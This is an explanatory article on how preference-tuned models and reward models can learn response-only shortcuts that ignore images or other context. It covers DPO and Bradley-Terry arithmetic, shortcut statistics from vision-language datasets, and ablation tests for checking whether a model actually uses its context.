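# Preference learning that ignores its context: response-only shortcuts in preference-tuned models and reward models

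## Preference learning and the context it depends on

Preference learning trains AI models on comparisons. A person (or another model) marks the better of two responses to a request, rather than writing an ideal one, and training then makes responses of the marked kind more likely. Developers usually do this once a model already writes fluently and follows instructions, to make it more helpful and less prone to harmful or false output. Every comparison has a context, which includes a question and often also an image, a document fetched by a search, or the output of a software tool. But the better response often has recognisable wording, so a model can learn to predict which response was marked better while making little use of the context.

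Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* with a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The other gives no name, because the photograph shows none. Human annotators, who can see the photograph, prefer the answer without a name.

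Which of the two answers is better depends on the photograph. Without it, the answer with the name looks better because it is specific and cites an inscription on the bench as evidence. If the bench really had that inscription, the annotators should have preferred the answer with the name, even though the wording of both answers would be the same.

The two answers and the mark form a *preference pair*, meaning two responses to the same context, one chosen and the other rejected. *Context* means everything a response should depend on, which for the bench is the question and the photograph.

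### Where the pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic recipe, in which a model produces two responses to each prompt and human labelers pick one. Actual datasets are more elaborate. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a text dataset, three to five people independently judge each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. The dataset excludes a pair if even one annotator called both responses invalid, and keeps the three judgments that agree best for each remaining pair. For images, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which existing reward models suggest a ranking of several responses to annotators, who then rate the responses on a five-point scale and highlight problems such as hallucinations (invented content).

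Other pairs are made by altering a single response. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the false segments in a model's description of an image. The original was the rejected response and the corrected text was the chosen one. Responses average about 64 words with 2.65 corrected segments, so the two versions share most of their wording. The POVID dataset starts with an accurate image description and adds errors to make the rejected response. How a pair is made matters because two freely written responses can differ in length, tone and layout as well as accuracy, and any of those differences might reveal which response was chosen.

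Preference labels are imperfect. To build *VL-RewardBench*, a test set of paired responses about images, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked 3,785 pairs by hand and kept 932. They discarded pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both responses were incorrect, and pairs in which both responses were correct and differed only in style. Training on a label that reflects only style teaches a model to prefer that style regardless of the image. They had selected the 3,785 pairs because small models all misjudged them, so bad labels are presumably less common in ordinary data.

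### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Developers train a *reward model* on preference pairs to give a numerical score to a response in its context. The model is usually a language model with one added layer. The language model takes the context $x$ and the response $y$ together as input and produces a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. The added layer turns that list into a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$.

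Nobody labels the data with rewards, though. Annotators only say which response they prefer, so training needs a link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, which means minimising

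$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen response ("winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. The added amount can even vary with the context, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the context $x$ imply the same preferences. Pairs of responses to the same question therefore determine how responses to one question rank against each other, but not how a response to one question compares with a response to another.

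### From reward model to DPO

Once a reward model exists, the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the language model write responses and adjusts it to earn higher scores. It also charges a price for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same language model before this stage began. For a given context the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

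The first term is the average reward of the model $\pi$'s responses. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes $\pi$ according to how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Its derivation begins with the fact that the maximisation has an exact solution:

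$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each response, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by the total $Z(x)$, called the *partition function*, so that the results again sum to one. The resulting model $\pi_r$ is the best possible one because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

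The solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response anyone could write. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only a difference of two such rewards:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\right] - \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\right]$$

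$Z$ depends on the context, not on the individual response. Both responses answer the same question about the same photograph, so the $Z$ term is the same in both brackets and cancels.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose the bench question had only two possible answers, that the reference model gave the honest one probability 0.2 and the invented one 0.8, that their rewards were 2 and 0, and that $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.2 \times e^2 + 0.8 \times 1 \approx 2.28$, and the new probabilities are about 0.65 and 0.35. The log ratio of new to old probability is about 1.18 for the honest answer and −0.82 for the invented one. Each log ratio is lower than its answer's reward by the same amount, $\log Z \approx 0.82$, so the difference between them is exactly 2, the true gap in reward.

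What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one and to adjust it until it makes the annotators' choices probable. That gives the DPO loss, here with the logarithm of each ratio written as a difference of two logarithms:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

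Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid, written $\hat r$, is an *implicit reward*, a score based on how much more likely a response is under the trained model than under the reference model. A language model tuned this way is therefore also a reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have an added scoring layer. Both can train on the same pairs with the same loss, and they differ only in how they compute the score. But the implicit models relied more on the particular words of a response, and their accuracy fell more when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses.

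### One loss value by hand

This example uses the bench pair again, with invented numbers. The log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so values in the tens are normal.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: gives no name | −44 | −40 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Rejected: invents a name | −30 | −36 | −6 | −0.6 |

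The implicit rewards differ by 1.0, the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.731, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.313$. Before training, the two models were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. So training has gone well on this pair.

The trained model still gives the invented name a higher probability than the honest answer (log-probabilities of −36 and −40, a factor of about 55). The loss measures movement relative to the reference model, so a pair can count as correctly ranked long before the model would write the chosen response. The pair also has less influence on training as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, weights every pair by the sigmoid of the rejected reward minus the chosen one. For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.27.

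All four log probabilities in the table come from models that receive the photograph as input, but a model may not use an input it receives. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a small model scored about as well on a hallucination benchmark when every image was removed from the preference data used for DPO as when the images were kept.

### Shortcuts, grounding and qualities worth learning

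A *response-only shortcut* is a feature of the response text that predicts the preference label in the training data without the context. Length is the standard example. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. They also mention bold type, bullet points and stock openings, and *DynaCF* (2026) adds markers of confidence. Some shortcuts are less obvious. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied a dataset with responses from 21 chat models and found that their reward models had picked up on the characteristic styles of the chat models people tended to favour.

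A shortcut displaces *grounding*, the dependence of a response on the evidence in its context. Yu and colleagues define hallucinations as responses that are not factually grounded in the image, which ties grounding to accuracy. It helps to separate the two, because a response can be true but ungrounded. For example, a model that replies "the photograph does not show the name" to every question about parks is correct in the bench example without using the image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, use the term "visual neglect" for the underlying tendency of a model to rely on what the text alone suggests.

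The definition of a shortcut needs one restriction, because taken literally it would include good grammar. Grammatical responses probably win more often, and a reader can recognise them without seeing the photograph, but grammar is itself a reason to prefer a response. One test is to keep both responses the same and change the photograph. A garbled sentence is a defect whatever the photograph shows, but naming the park can be right for one photograph of a bench and wrong for another. Length is a shortcut for a different reason. Hardly anyone wants it for its own sake, and it serves as a proxy for thoroughness, which a padded answer lacks.

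Harmlessness, like grammar, can mostly be judged from the response alone. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses 9,369 preference pairs made from *BeaverTails-V*, a safety dataset that groups responses to the same image and question. Each pair matches a safe response with an unsafe one and prefers the safe one. A model that rejects a threat or a recipe for poison without using the image has learned something correct. But the image sometimes matters, since advice to mix the contents of two bottles can be harmless or dangerous depending on the labels in the photograph.

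Researchers disagree about how much reward a response should earn regardless of its prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, write the reward as a sum, $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$. The part $r_2$ evaluates the response overall and is the same for every prompt, while $r_1$ depends on the prompt and response together. They allow $r_2$, but treat a large gap in it between two responses as prejudice and steer training away from such pairs. Liu and colleagues are stricter. They add training examples in which neither response belongs to the prompt and label them all ties. This is sensible for length and bullet points but seems wrong for harmlessness, because an abusive irrelevant reply ties with a polite irrelevant one. The original pairs stay in the training set and can still teach the difference, but the added ties counteract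 them.

Informativeness is both a real virtue and a shortcut. Instructions for judges commonly ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. Zou and colleagues point out that checking accuracy requires the image, while a judge can assess the other qualities from the text. They had a language model pick the more informative answer in each pair of an image benchmark without seeing the image. In 32% of the pairs, as in the bench example, people had preferred the less informative answer. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would therefore agree with people about two-thirds of the time.

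## How the training loss falls without the context

The preference loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, and a reward model can widen that gap without using the context. If the honest answer about the park bench scores higher, the loss falls by the same amount whether the model is responding to the missing inscription or scores cautious answers higher in general. The label doesn't distinguish these causes because it records only which response won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models trained this way therefore work only for qualities that matter in almost every context and are visible on the surface of a response, such as politeness and detail.

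### What a pair keeps and what it cancels

The split that Mao and colleagues proposed, $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$, makes the problem visible. For two responses in the same context, the gap in reward is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[r_1(x,y_w) - r_1(x,y_l)\big] + \big[r_2(y_w) - r_2(y_l)\big]$$

The response-only part $r_2$ does not cancel, because the two responses differ, unlike the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO. The $r_2$ part would cancel if the response stayed fixed and the context changed, as in conditional preference objectives. A wider gap in $r_2$ lowers the loss exactly as much as an equally wide gap in $r_1$, and a training step ensures only that the sum of the two gaps grows.

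Repeated response pairs could expose a reward model that relies on $r_2$. If the same two responses appeared in many contexts with different winners, no fixed ranking of them would fit the labels. But there are vastly more possible responses than training examples, as Mao and colleagues point out, so a given pair usually appears with only one prompt. A lookup table of winning responses could therefore bring the training loss close to zero without storing any prompts. The table would be useless for new responses. A shortcut such as length, however, also works on new responses from the same source, so ordinary held-out test data will not reveal that the model uses it.

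Any reward function can be written as $r_1 + r_2$, since $r_1$ can hold whatever $r_2$ leaves out, so another rule has to determine the split. Mao and colleagues determine it separately for each pair of responses. They compute the reward gap under many prompts from the dataset, giving more weight to prompts likely to have produced those responses. Then they find the constant that makes the average predicted preference exactly 50% when subtracted from every gap. This constant is the gap in $r_2$, and the remainder under each prompt is the gap in $r_1$.

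For example, suppose a reward model scores the honest bench answer 3 points ahead for the real photograph and 1 point ahead for another photograph in which the name is legible. With equal weight on the two photographs, the response-only part is a constant 2. The context part is then +1 for the real photograph and −1 for the legible one, which correspond to preferences of 73% and 27% and average to 50%. The context part favors the correct answer for both photographs, but the response-only part outweighs it for the legible one, so the reward model gets that photograph wrong. If the training data contain only the real photograph, this error does not affect the loss. Mao and colleagues caution that the additive form may not suit every reward model, and they do not use the context part as a score by itself.

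### An example with an 85% shortcut

How far can the loss fall on $r_2$ alone? Suppose a shortcut points to the chosen response in a share $p$ of the pairs, with the same strength in every pair, and that the reward model has learned nothing else. The response that the shortcut favours then leads by the same margin $m$ each time. The lead is right in a share $p$ of the pairs and wrong in the rest, so the average loss is

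$$L(m) = -p \ln \sigma(m) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, or $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.85$, the best margin is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.423. A larger margin would reduce the loss on the 85% of pairs by less than it would increase the loss on the other 15%. The same arithmetic applies to DPO, where the margin is a difference between implicit rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.73 means that the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is 17.3 higher than under the reference model.

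The gradient weights also shrink. A pair's weight is one minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice, so it is 0.15 for the pairs that the shortcut gets right and 0.85 for the others. The average weight falls from 0.5 at the start to $0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.255$, or $2p(1-p)$ in general.

| Pairs the shortcut gets right | Best response-only margin | Loss | Average gradient weight |
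|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 68% | 0.75 | 0.627 | 0.435 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.423 | 0.255 |
| 99.5% | 5.29 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

Suppose the reward model started to use the photograph, and this added a small amount to the margin of the chosen response in every pair. The loss would fall by that amount times the average weight. At 85%, the first steps towards using the context lower the loss about half as much as they would have at the start of training. At 99.5%, they lower it about a fiftieth as much, so training provides almost no signal to use the context.

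Both figures occur in real data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models with the images removed, and these picked the chosen response in about 85% of test pairs from two image datasets and 99.5% from a third. (The models still received the question, so their accuracy is not strictly response-only.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the shrinking weight as a form of implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the reward model does not yet rank with confidence. This is useful if the confidence is well founded. But a shortcut can make the model confident about a pair before it has learned what that pair shows about the context. The pairs on which the shortcut fails keep a high weight, and they supply half of the total weight when the shortcut works on 85% of pairs. At 99.5%, only one pair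 in 200 is left to correct the shortcut, and many of those may be labelling errors.

The result depends on the assumption that the shortcut is equally strong in every pair. Real shortcuts vary in strength, since a response three times as long is a clearer cue than one with two extra words. Suppose the shortcut fully determines the preferred response in 70% of the pairs and gives no information about the other 30%, where the reward model has to guess. Its accuracy is again 85%, but the loss can fall to 0.208 and the average weight to 0.15. For a given accuracy, uniform strength leaves the most signal for the context, provided that the margins match the true odds. However, the example is pessimistic in assuming that the reward model learns the shortcut completely before it starts learning from the context. A model that learns both together can make some use of the larger early gradients to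 learn from the context.

### A limit on what the context can teach

The loss of 0.423 is also an entropy. It measures, in natural-log units, how uncertain the label $Y$ remains to someone who sees the two responses in random order and knows the shortcut. No reward model that uses only the responses can do better on average. Adding the context can lower the loss further, but only by the information it carries about the label beyond what the responses already reveal:

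$$I(Y; \text{context} \mid \text{responses}) = H(Y \mid \text{responses}) - H(Y \mid \text{responses}, \text{context}) \le H(Y \mid \text{responses})$$

The context can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.423 in the 85% example and 0.031 in the 99.5% example. Annotator mistakes reduce these amounts. If annotators mark the wrong response in a random 5% of pairs, even a reward model that reads every photograph perfectly has a loss of 0.199, so the context can lower the loss by only 0.224 in the 85% example.

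Li and colleagues use a version of this quantity for images. They divide the information that the image adds by the uncertainty that the text leaves. The result ranges from zero, when the image adds nothing, to one, when the image determines the label. This ratio is the theoretical basis for their remedy, which gives more weight to pairs that a text-only reward model does poorly on. The derivation treats training losses as entropies, which is exact only for models that have reached the lowest possible loss.

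The limit is a property of the dataset. A small value means that the training loss would hardly change if a model ignored the context, but it does not prove that the model does so. The limit is also an average, so a dataset with a low limit can still contain pairs that nobody could judge without the photograph.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Length bias is hard to avoid because people like detailed and comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* calls it one of the inevitable biases of reward-model data. The chosen response is the longer one in 67.8% of the RLHF-V training pairs, by Li and colleagues' count, and in 59.8% of those in VLFeedback, an image dataset with preferences from GPT-4V. In POVID the share is only 31.5%, but a reward model can use length just as well there by learning to prefer the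 shorter response.

Length alone cannot explain accuracies of 85% and above. A reward model that only compared lengths in RLHF-V would be right about 68% of the time, and its loss would not fall below about 0.63. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the accuracy of the text-only reward models dropped only slightly. Other cues in the wording must account for most of their accuracy.

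Some of these cues arise because the chosen and rejected responses were produced in different ways. In POVID, the errors inserted into rejected responses often add descriptive details that the question did not ask for. Li and colleagues conclude from individual cases that reward models learned to associate such details with bad responses. In one constructed example, slightly rewording both responses made the reward model prefer the wrong one.

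Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied a common recipe in which a stronger model writes the chosen responses and the model being trained writes the rejected ones. With GPT-4o as the stronger model, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. A linear classifier also separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. When the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them, the loss fell slowly and the two groups overlapped.

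The models that learned fast were less safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave a fully harmful response to 56% of a set of adversarial requests after training on GPT-4o's responses to safety-related prompts, compared with 16% after training on its own ranked responses. Scores on general benchmarks differed little between the training methods. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned GPT-4o's style instead of safety, but they could not identify the feature responsible. In a related dataset, whose chosen responses came from the original human-labelled data, they equalised average length, removed formatting marks and matched the relevance of the two responses. The rate of harmful responses was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively.

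This evidence about context is indirect, because the shortcut here displaced harmlessness, which can mostly be judged from the response alone. But the gradient shrinks for everything else a pair could teach, so the model should also learn less about using a photograph. Choosing pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart doesn't solve the problem by itself. The safest models came from moderately separable data, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels provide too weak a signal when the two responses are nearly alike.

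A model may also rely on shortcuts because it learns them sooner. Li and colleagues argue that text features are easier to learn than visual ones because an image contains so many shapes, textures and background details. To test this, they varied the number of sub-images the reward model could divide an image into, expecting a finer division to make visual details easier to pick up. More sub-images did not change accuracy on test data from the training source. Accuracy on data from other sources mostly improved, except for reward models trained on VLFeedback, but the gains were modest and dependence on text barely fell between 6 and 12 sub-images. The results are consistent with their explanation, but they do not show which features the reward models learned first.

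Mao and colleagues come closer to measuring the order, though for text. They built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time and tracked the context and response-only parts of the reward gap at four points during training. The context part grew gradually. The response-only part grew much faster in pairs where the longer response had won and fell in pairs where the shorter one had.

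### Vision-agnostic and vision-grounded pairs

A pair's contribution to a DPO training step is a weight times a difference of two gradients:

$$\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A shortcut shrinks the weight, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that the bracket is also small in many image datasets, at least for the parameters that handle vision. They call a pair *vision-agnostic* if it comes from editing text, as the pairs in RLHF-V and POVID do. The two responses are so similar that their gradients nearly cancel. In a *vision-grounded* pair, the chosen response is to a clearer version of the image and the rejected response is to a degraded one. The chosen response depends far more on visual detail, so the bracket should stay large.

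The argument divides the parameters into a vision-dominant and a language-dominant set, and assumes that the gradient for the vision-dominant set is larger when a response depends more on the image. The main text presents this link as a proposition, but the appendix labels it an assumption. The argument also assumes that whoever edits a response has no new visual evidence, which is doubtful for RLHF-V, where people corrected descriptions against the image. And a small gradient can still point in a useful direction. When two descriptions differ only in the corrected segments, the difference between their gradients comes from those segments, and the image determines which version is right.

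Zhang and colleagues had models generate their own preference pairs from the questions and images of RLHF-V, without its human labels. For a "focus" pair, they located the part of the image the model attended to most. The model then generated the chosen response from the image plus an enlarged view of that part, and the rejected response from the image with that part erased. For a "robustness" pair, the model generated the rejected response from an image with added noise. It generated the chosen response from the clean image, using a decoding method that amplifies the difference between its outputs for the clean and noisy versions.

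Ordinary DPO on these pairs still compares two responses in one context, so the response-only part of the reward remains. The way the pairs were built may even add a shortcut. The chosen responses in the focus pairs came from a special prompt that was not used for the rejected ones, and the chosen responses in the robustness pairs came from a special decoding method. Either could leave a recognisable style. An additional calibration loss instead raises the trained model's probability for the chosen response given the enlarged view, relative to its probability for the same response given the erased image.

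For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results on POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image) and HallusionBench (a test of fine visual distinctions) were as follows:

| Training | POPE, F1 score | HallusionBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 85.1 | 48.2% |
| DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections | 86.4 | 51.3% |
| P²-DPO | 87.4 | 55.6% |
| P²-DPO without focus pairs | 85.8 | 51.1% |
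| P²-DPO without robustness pairs | 85.3 | 52.1% |
| P²-DPO without the calibration loss | 86.2 | 53.4% |

The full method beats DPO trained on human corrections, and does so again with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B (65.2% against 62.6% on HallusionBench). With the 3-billion-parameter version, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead on that test, at 59.1% against 58.6%. The lower rows support the theory less. With only one type of vision-grounded pair, the model did about as well as with the supposedly vision-agnostic human corrections, and a little worse on POPE. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the new pairs are both vision-grounded and written by the model itself, and DPO may learn more easily from text the model would have produced anyway.

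Zhang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. For questions about text in images, they calculated the ratio of attention inside the region containing the answer to attention outside it. This ratio rose from 14.7 to 18.7 after training with P²-DPO, and to 15.6 with ordinary DPO. The 14.7 and 18.7 match the appendix's values for a single layer of the network, to within rounding. Across all 32 layers, the average ratio rose from 5.54 to 5.64, and the share of attention on the image as a whole rose from 19.7% to 20.6%. They did not measure the gradients that the argument is about or test the trained models with the images blanked out.

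## Testing whether a model uses its context

*Context ablations* directly test whether a model uses its context, which training loss and ordinary test accuracy do not show. They change the context and check whether the output changes. They take four main forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the context during training | Questions, responses and labels | The training input, and therefore the model |
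| Remove the context at test time | Trained model, question and responses | The context is missing or blank |
| Swap in an unrelated context | Trained model, question and responses | The context comes from another example |
| Swap in a counterfactual context | Trained model, question, responses and most of the context | The detail that decides the correct answer |

In the park bench example, a researcher could train a reward model without photographs, or blank out the photograph for a model trained with them. The researcher could also replace the photograph with one of a kitchen, or with one in which the park's name is legible on the bench. Only the photograph with the legible name should reverse the model's preference.

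The idea predates DPO. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their wording gave clues to the label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", where the clue is "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) showed that classifiers could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), this also works when language models write the hypotheses.

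In visual question answering, the equivalent problem is a *language prior*, an answer that is usually right for a question whatever the image shows. *Yin and Yang* (2015) countered it with pairs of similar scenes for which the same yes-or-no question has opposite answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) extended the idea to a large dataset, VQA v2, which pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. Every model tested did significantly worse on VQA v2 than on the unbalanced original.

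### Removing the context during training

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher removes part of the input from the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. High accuracy means the remaining input contains cues to the label. Li and colleagues used this kind of test to get the 85% and 99.5% they reported for reward models without images.

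The cues can be very strong. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result exposes a weakness in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, because it came from a different model. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a successful baseline proves that a cue exists but doesn't prove that other models use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person who learns from examples that make cheating possible. Even if the person has to cheat when the context is hidden, they may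 still learn the task properly when they can see everything.

Low accuracy from a hypothesis-only model does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. A model without the premise can only guess, while a model with it can score 100% by reading one word. The real SNLI data has a milder form of this problem. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.10%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which removed 15% of the errors. Using this cue takes both parts of the input, so it is not a response-only shortcut, but it requires little understanding of the premise.

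### Removing the context at test time

The next test measures the trained model's accuracy without its context, called the *blind score*. This score depends heavily on the questions, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six other benchmarks, where the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on a medical benchmark and 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about images of documents.

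Testing a model on the same questions before and after training is more informative. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Patho-R1, a model tuned for pathology, with the general model it came from. On one benchmark, tuning raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them. So the images added 15.3 points to the tuned model's accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the general model.

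A high blind score can have several causes. One is knowledge of what is usually true. Another is giving the same answer every time, when that answer happens to be a common label. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traced many of the scores that persisted without images to this pattern. The responses can also reveal the context that was removed. If two descriptions of a missing photograph both mention a wooden bench beside a lake, a reward model can infer that the photograph shows them, and then give a lower score to the description that adds a detail unlikely in such a scene.

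A low blind score is also ambiguous, because models rarely see blank inputs in training and accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reject test-time removal as a measure of reliance for this reason. The choice of blank input can also matter. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a noise image, a black image and a white image as blanks in repeated runs of an experiment on how visual information moves through a model. The results agreed to within about one percentage point on two kinds of task, but on recognition the noise image gave 81.9% and the other two gave 91.7%.

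The wording of the prompt also changes the score. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two conditions. In one, they asked each question as if the image were there. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the guessing prompt, so a researcher who uses only that prompt may underestimate how much a model can do without images.

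A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it was present. If the prior and the image both point to the correct answer, a model that uses the image will give that answer both times. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of answers as a behavioural proxy.

### Swapping in an unrelated context

Replacing the context with one from another example avoids giving the model a strange, blank input. Elazar and colleagues did this for ten datasets. In language inference, they kept the hypothesis and drew five premises at random from other examples. A random premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes "neutral". Among the cases where the model had originally predicted a different label, they measured the share of predictions that changed, which they call *attentiveness*.

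The results differed more between datasets than between models. Fine-tuned models changed 97–100% of their predictions on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47–82% on MNLI, a larger one. On VQA v2, the two models tested changed about 64% and 65% of their answers when the image changed, and about 89% and 90% when the question did. Accuracy and attentiveness could also move in opposite directions. More worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate, but its attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of them.

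These results also show that training a model on only part of the input is a poor way to predict how a model trained on the full input behaves. In reading comprehension, models trained on part of the input beat the most-common-answer baseline by 32 to 71 points, which suggests severe shortcuts, but models trained on the full input changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap.

A random swap has two weaknesses. First, the old answer may still be correct by chance, as "no" often is for a yes-or-no question about an image. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped SNLI examples by hand, the expected label was right in only 70%, because SNLI's premises are image captions and many describe similar people. They left SNLI out of the study. Second, the test can be too easy. A model that only checks whether the premise and hypothesis share words would score close to 100%, since random pairs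 share few. In the park bench example, noticing that a kitchen contains no bench is much easier than reading an inscription.

### Swapping in a counterfactual context

A counterfactual swap changes only the part of the input that decides the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples by hand, half of them from SNLI. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, so these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

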